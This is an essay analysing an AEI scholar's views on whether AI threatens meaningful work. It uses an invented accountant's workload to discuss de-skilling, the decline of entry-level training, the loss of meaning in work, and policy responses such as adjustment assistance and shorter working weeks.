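*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes a common response to worries like Orrell's, which is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. The evidence that they will is mixed. Jacobs found that people attached to their jobs for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something similar if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their present job. People who work mainly for the pay were less likely to say so. In the Texas and Illinois trial, leisure grew most.

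But a basic income need not push anyone out of work, which is why the Niskanen Center calls the debate about purpose a red herring. Suppose a woman receives $1,000 a month and finds a part-time job that pays $1,500. If the payment is a means-tested benefit that falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns, she ends up with $1,750, only $750 more than before. With a basic income she keeps all $2,500, before tax. So although a basic income makes it easier to quit a job, it removes the penalty that means-tested benefits impose on taking one. The Economic Security Project, which favors an income floor for displaced workers, adds that cash should not be used to justify displacing them. Brookings' *Universal basic income as a policy response to current challenges* rejects a basic income as extremely expensive and proposes income support that rewards work, which would fit Orrell's views better.

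How a society shares out its free time may matter as much as how it shares out income. In Fortune (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok treats 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week as the same thing, since both cut work by two-fifths. They may be the same for output, but they are very different for the benefits Orrell cares about, because with a three-day week everybody still has colleagues, a routine and an answer to the question of what they do. Using British survey data, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found in 2019 that about eight hours of paid work a week brought most of the mental health benefit of having a job. If that holds more widely, a country with far less work to do would be wiser to shorten everyone's week than to pay some people to stay home. A basic income could then replace part of the lost wages.

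## What his view implies for how AI is used

If a job gives people purpose and company as well as pay, it matters which parts of the job AI takes over. Orrell hopes AI will do the repetitive mental work and leave judgment, persuasion and care to people. In *AI and the Future of Work Looks Bright* (2025), he wrote that jobs improve when technology takes over routine tasks, because workers can spend more time on higher-level ones. His examples include coders who program faster and call center workers who handle inquiries more easily.

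Deseret News' *It's Leverage, Not Magic* (2025) says AI leaves people with "meaning-making, explanation, persuasion" and combining knowledge from different fields. The column is almost certainly Orrell's, since its author, like Orrell, teaches a yearly AEI course on education and careers. Its main evidence is a conversation with one former student, a junior business consultant who compares AI to an extra set of hands.

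### An accountant's week

Dana is an invented accountant who keeps the books for 12 small businesses. The hours below are invented too.

| Task | Hours a week before AI | Hours with AI | What is left for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering and matching invoices | 14 | 2 | Checking entries the software could not match |
| Preparing statements and tax returns | 10 | 3 | Reviewing drafts |
| Looking for errors and odd payments | 6 | 4 | Deciding whether a payment is a mistake or a fraud |
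| Deciding how to treat unclear items | 4 | 4 | All of it |
| Explaining figures and persuading clients to act | 4 | 4 | All of it |
| Helping clients through a bad year | 2 | 2 | All of it |

AI frees 21 of Dana's 40 hours, and Orrell's hope depends on how those hours are used. She could spend them with clients or go home earlier, or her employer could give her more clients. If a dozen businesses take 19 hours a week, one accountant can serve about 25 in a 40-hour week, so a firm with ten accountants and 120 clients would need only five accountants. Those five would have more interesting jobs than before, while the other five would have to look for work.

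*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) models this choice by giving each task its own level of fulfillment. If AI takes over the least fulfilling tasks, workers can move to more fulfilling ones and benefit even if the firm produces no more. But they need some control over the time they save, and Dana loses that control if her employer doubles her client list.

AI may not take over the dull tasks first. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues found in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) that tasks workers associate with happiness or a sense of agency may be disproportionately exposed to AI. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went without chatbots, participants realized that they themselves had been handing over even the core tasks of their professions to save time. Three said work done with AI felt "not their own".

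### Will judgment and care stay human?

Orrell's hope also depends on a lasting difference between what people and machines do well. Researchers have often located that difference in social intelligence or in tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* argues that drawing such fixed lines is misguided because technology has kept crossing them.

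AEI's *Humans Are the Loop* (2025) gives Orrell's view some support. It describes an analysis of 1.3 billion job postings, which found that jobs reshaped by AI still depended heavily on human skills. Medicine is a harder test of his view. Kolata's *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) describes a Stanford internist who rehearses difficult conversations about dying with a chatbot and is uneasy about how good it is at finding ways to talk to patients. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Wachter expects AI to learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate statement of the problem, which many doctors until recently thought only people could do. He still believes patients will value other things a physician brings.

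Orrell turned to medicine in *Doctor, Patient, and AI*, published on October 5, 2026. According to its summary, AI's promise of efficiency in health care depends on balancing the physician's objective knowledge with the patient's subjective wisdom. This gives patients a larger part in their own care but leaves open whether the one listening to them must be human.

A better basis for his hope is that people may want a human even where a machine does equally well. *The End of Work?* (2026), from *Faster, Please!*, the newsletter of Orrell's AEI colleague James Pethokoukis, points out that people pay for live music and personal trainers even though recordings and apps exist. It also argues that a person must ultimately take responsibility for some decisions. Dana's clients may well want her with them during a tax audit, but few will pay extra to have a human decide how to classify a van.

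### Orrell's own warning

In *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy*, a June 2025 AEI report that he wrote alone, Orrell is much less optimistic about mid-level office workers. A job is de-skilled when a machine takes over tasks that once needed a trained person. Automation did this to factory work in the 1980s and 1990s, and Orrell expects AI to do it to the work of medical schedulers, insurance claims processors and financial advisers. These workers may have to learn more advanced skills, move to a related field or, at worst, take a lower-paid job.

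The report covers finance, business services, government, and health care and social assistance, which together employ about 76 million Americans. In finance, Orrell expects fewer jobs in basic data analysis, compliance monitoring and routine advice, and more for senior people who manage AI projects and specialists who supervise the systems. Dana's firm illustrates both his hope, in the accountants who stay, and his warning, in those who leave. He predicts a "compressed middle", with fewer mid-skill jobs and slightly more at both ends, though his curve showing this is an illustration, not an estimate.

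He thinks the people who do best will combine technical knowledge with non-cognitive skills such as communication, teamwork, self-control and readiness to learn. Newer data weaken one of his supporting facts. Using 2023 data, he reported that unemployment among liberal arts graduates was about half that among computer scientists and engineers. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* cites 2026 data from the New York Fed in which computer science majors still have some of the highest unemployment rates of any graduates, but so do anthropology and art history majors.

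Another of his examples is in tension with his research on friendship at work. He praises a Harvard Business School study of Procter & Gamble in which AI improved the work of teams, and adds in a footnote that individuals with AI also outperformed teams without it. He takes this as a sign of how productive AI can make people. An employer could take it as a reason to have fewer people work together, which would leave workers with less of the companionship that Orrell values.

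### Losing meaning before losing the job

Even the accountants who stay may find their work less satisfying. In *Replaceable but Employed*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper published in July, Gans (2026) models workers who value not only pay but also producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. In the model, a machine that can do the task reduces that difference, even if nobody ever uses the machine, but what the workers produce is just as useful as before.

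The size of the loss depends on the value a worker believes would exist without her. *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), SmarterArticles' account of the model, calls this the "perceived fallback". Suppose Dana's accounts are worth 100 to a client, and she thinks a mediocre replacement's would be worth 40, so she believes she makes a difference of 60. If she then sees software produce accounts worth 90, that difference shrinks to 10, although her own work is as good as ever.

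This can change the cost of filling the job. Say Dana values the difference she makes at $10,000 a year, so she accepts $70,000 for a job she would otherwise do only for $80,000. Software that does the whole job equally well costs its developer $73,000 a year to supply, so the developer can't undercut her. Once she knows the software exists, the difference she makes is worth only $2,000 to her, and she wants $78,000 to stay. The developer can now win the contract by charging just under $78,000. It makes almost $5,000 a year, while the firm pays about $8,000 more than before for the same accounts. The software is profitable even though it leaves the developer and the firm, taken together, about $3,000 a year worse off.

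If an existing contract fixes Dana's salary at $80,000, she bears the loss herself. The job used to pay $10,000 more than the least she would accept, and now it pays $2,000 more. She stays, so employment and wage statistics don't change. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans distinguishes a machine's quality from its publicity. Better quality improves output, but publicity by itself only weakens human work, so a developer can profit from a demonstration that helps no customer.

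Gans's model is a problem for Orrell's hope that AI will take the drudgery. People accept lower pay for meaningful tasks, and a developer can profit by removing that meaning, so the developer may prefer to automate the more meaningful of two tasks. Orrell's idea of vocation also combines wanting a problem solved with wanting to be needed to solve it, and Gans's model separates the two. Someone who wants to solve a problem should be glad when a machine solves it, but she may also have liked being needed.

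It is unclear how common this is. SmarterArticles cites a study of 20 European countries that linked a 389 percent average rise in robot use between 2005 and 2020 to a 3.5 percent loss of meaning for the average worker. That effect is small, and it concerns robots that firms had already installed. SmarterArticles also describes a November 2026 survey of technology employees in which fear of displacement led to anxious overwork and then burnout, most strongly among those who found their work most meaningful. Orrell and Veldran called loving one's work the best protection against burnout, but it may make burnout worse when workers fear being displaced.

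### Why firms stop training beginners

Orrell told Frazier that AI most helps people who have spent 15 or 20 years building tacit knowledge, because they already understand their business. This surprised him, as he had recently expected young people to gain the most. Firms used to hire beginners partly to do simple tasks and partly to have experienced staff later. AI can now do many of those tasks, so the first reason is disappearing.

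Suppose a trainee costs Dana's firm $60,000 a year and does $55,000 worth of invoice matching, so training her costs a net $5,000. If software can do the same matching for $5,000, her work is worth only that much to the firm, and training her costs a net $55,000. Once she is useful, a rival can hire her without having paid for any of her training.

AEI's *Learning by Doing* (2025) reports some evidence that this is happening. Orrell probably wrote it, because the writer had also written a recent post on the same research, and the links for Orrell's interview on Tech Policy Podcast's *AI and Jobs* appear to include that post. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson found that since 2022 employment growth for early-career workers in AI-exposed jobs had lagged 13 percent behind their peers' in less exposed fields, while employment of experienced workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown.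 The economist Enrique Ide estimates that automating 30 percent of entry-level tasks would cut long-run US growth by more than 0.3 percentage points a year, because beginners would no longer learn what their older colleagues know.

AI may not be the main cause. The earlier post, AEI's *Did the Canaries Just Die?* (2025), mentions economic uncertainty and overhiring during the pandemic as other possible explanations. AEI's *The AI jobs bloodbath that keeps getting postponed*, which is not by Orrell, dates the slowdown in computer science hiring to early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Pethokoukis's newsletter also cites early evidence that AI tools help less experienced workers catch up with their seniors. That is compatible with Orrell's point, since AI can make a beginner better at a task and still leave employers with less reason to hire one.

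The young consultant in the Deseret News column no longer builds spreadsheets cell by cell, but he has to defend every number in them. The column treats the old tasks as background knowledge, but it doesn't explain how people will acquire that knowledge if they never do the tasks.

Orrell says the country should look for incentives, for both individuals and businesses, to preserve entry-level jobs. He did not tell Frazier what those incentives should be or how much they should cost. In the example above, the firm would need about $50,000 a year per trainee to be as willing to train as before, so a small tax credit would mostly reward firms that were going to hire anyway. Lower-paid apprenticeships would shift part of the cost to beginners, many of whom couldn't afford it.

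### What his proposals would do

His other proposals are more definite. Most come from the de-skilling report, where Orrell defends them mainly as ways to keep people employed and raise output. He does not say which of them support meaning in work, so the last column is an inference from his wider argument.

| Proposal | What it does for employability | What it does for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training accounts that workers control | Pays for skills in demand | Some, if workers can choose a field that suits them |
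| Automation Adjustment Assistance | Pays for retraining, relocation and part of a wage loss | Little, beyond time to find a better match |
| AI literacy from elementary school to the boardroom | Keeps workers useful | None directly |
| Better local forecasts of skill needs | Directs training money | None directly |
| Early education, mentoring and nurse visits to new mothers | Builds non-cognitive skills | A good deal, since the same skills help people form friendships and families |
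| Incentives for entry-level jobs | Gives people experience | A good deal, since beginners get colleagues, a routine and someone to learn from |

Orrell would expand the training accounts that have existed since 1998 and perhaps later turn them into savings accounts, like those for retirement, that workers, employers and government all pay into. A Kennedy-era program for workers who lost their jobs to trade lapsed in 2022. Automation Adjustment Assistance would revive it, extend it to workers who lose their jobs to automation, and include wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job.

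Orrell wants this help to go to people certified as having lost their jobs to automation. Officials would then have to decide whether a particular claims processor lost her job because of AI, when economists can't agree on whether AI is causing job losses across whole occupations. Offering the same help to anyone who loses a long-held job would avoid this problem but cost more.

He argues for early education because he thinks children acquire non-cognitive skills mainly at home and in their communities, and that when they miss out on these skills, the damage is difficult and expensive to repair later. He cites the Harvard economist David Deming's finding that jobs demanding strong social skills had grown as a share of employment while jobs demanding math but few social skills had shrunk. Deming's figures end in 2012, so they can't show what happens once chatbots are good at conversation.

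### How fast will it happen?

Orrell told Frazier that a transformed economy would take years to arrive, "decades maybe", and that electricity, his closest comparison, took 20 years. It took longer in manufacturing, where Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, dates the start of the change to the 1890s. Electricity overtook steam only around 1920, and the transition was not complete until the 1940s. Orrell explained that factories had been built upward around a central power source, and that electricity let owners spread production out on one level, but they had to rebuild to do so.

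AI needs much less new equipment on the user's side, as Orrell himself has said. He told a Cleveland Fed conference that the speed of change was "off the charts" because phones, office computers and broadband already deliver the technology (Lazette, 2025, *Millions ready to work but face barriers, new and old*). His two statements are consistent if people take up AI quickly and firms reorganize slowly. *The End of Work?* makes this argument about coding, where a programmer can start using a tool at once but a large company has to get it through security reviews, budgets and training. But a new company with no old procedures could skip much of that.

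Most of the evidence from late 2026 still favors slow change. Pethokoukis reports in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution* (2026) that a Fed paper found AI had played little if any role in the recent rise in US productivity growth. He wrote in *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI* (2026) that firms were still trying to make AI productive even as the technology kept improving. In *AI and Jobs* (2026), he forecasts disruption within the kind of churning labor market that workers already know.

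The job losses so far are narrow, but they have hit the workers Orrell warned about. AEI's article on the postponed "bloodbath" reports that employment has fallen about 13 percent among insurance-claims clerks and about 20 percent among secretaries and administrative assistants. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that several clerical occupations rank low on current use of AI but high on potential exposure to it. Part of the decline may therefore have other causes, and most of AI's effect on these jobs may be still to come.

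Adoption seems slow mostly because firms take time to reorganize, not because AI can't do the work. AI already writes much of the software that programmers used to write, and doctors are debating what it will leave for them to do. The comparison with electricity is of little help in predicting how long the delay will last, because AI improves every few months.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) divides the debate into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labor within about a decade, the patient expect several decades of gradual change, and the excited expect AI to create more work than it destroys. Orrell agrees with the patient about the timing and with the excited about the result. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) think it is very hard to know which occupations will thrive, and they consider scenarios ranging from gradual automation to the complete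 obsolescence of human labor.

Much of Orrell's program depends on change falling at the gradual end of that range. A child whose mother gets a nurse's visit in 2027 will start work in the mid-2040s. A training account helps only if employers still want the skill when the course ends, and subsidizing trainee accountants makes sense only if firms will need senior ones in ten years.

If change is fast, adjustment assistance would matter more, and so would Orrell's warning that people need more than money and the "playbook" of emergency options that AEI's *Learning by Doing* asks policymakers to prepare. A Brookings report on AI and the workforce groups the available policies into brakes, which slow automation; steers, which influence what employers and workers choose; buffers, which strengthen the safety net; and shifts, which change the role of paid work, the length of the working week or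 who shares in the wealth. Orrell's proposals are mostly steers, with adjustment assistance as a partial buffer. He offers no brakes because he considers the spread of AI inevitable and desirable. But his argument about meaning gives him a reason to consider shifts, especially a shorter week, which would let the other five accountants at Dana's firm keep their jobs.
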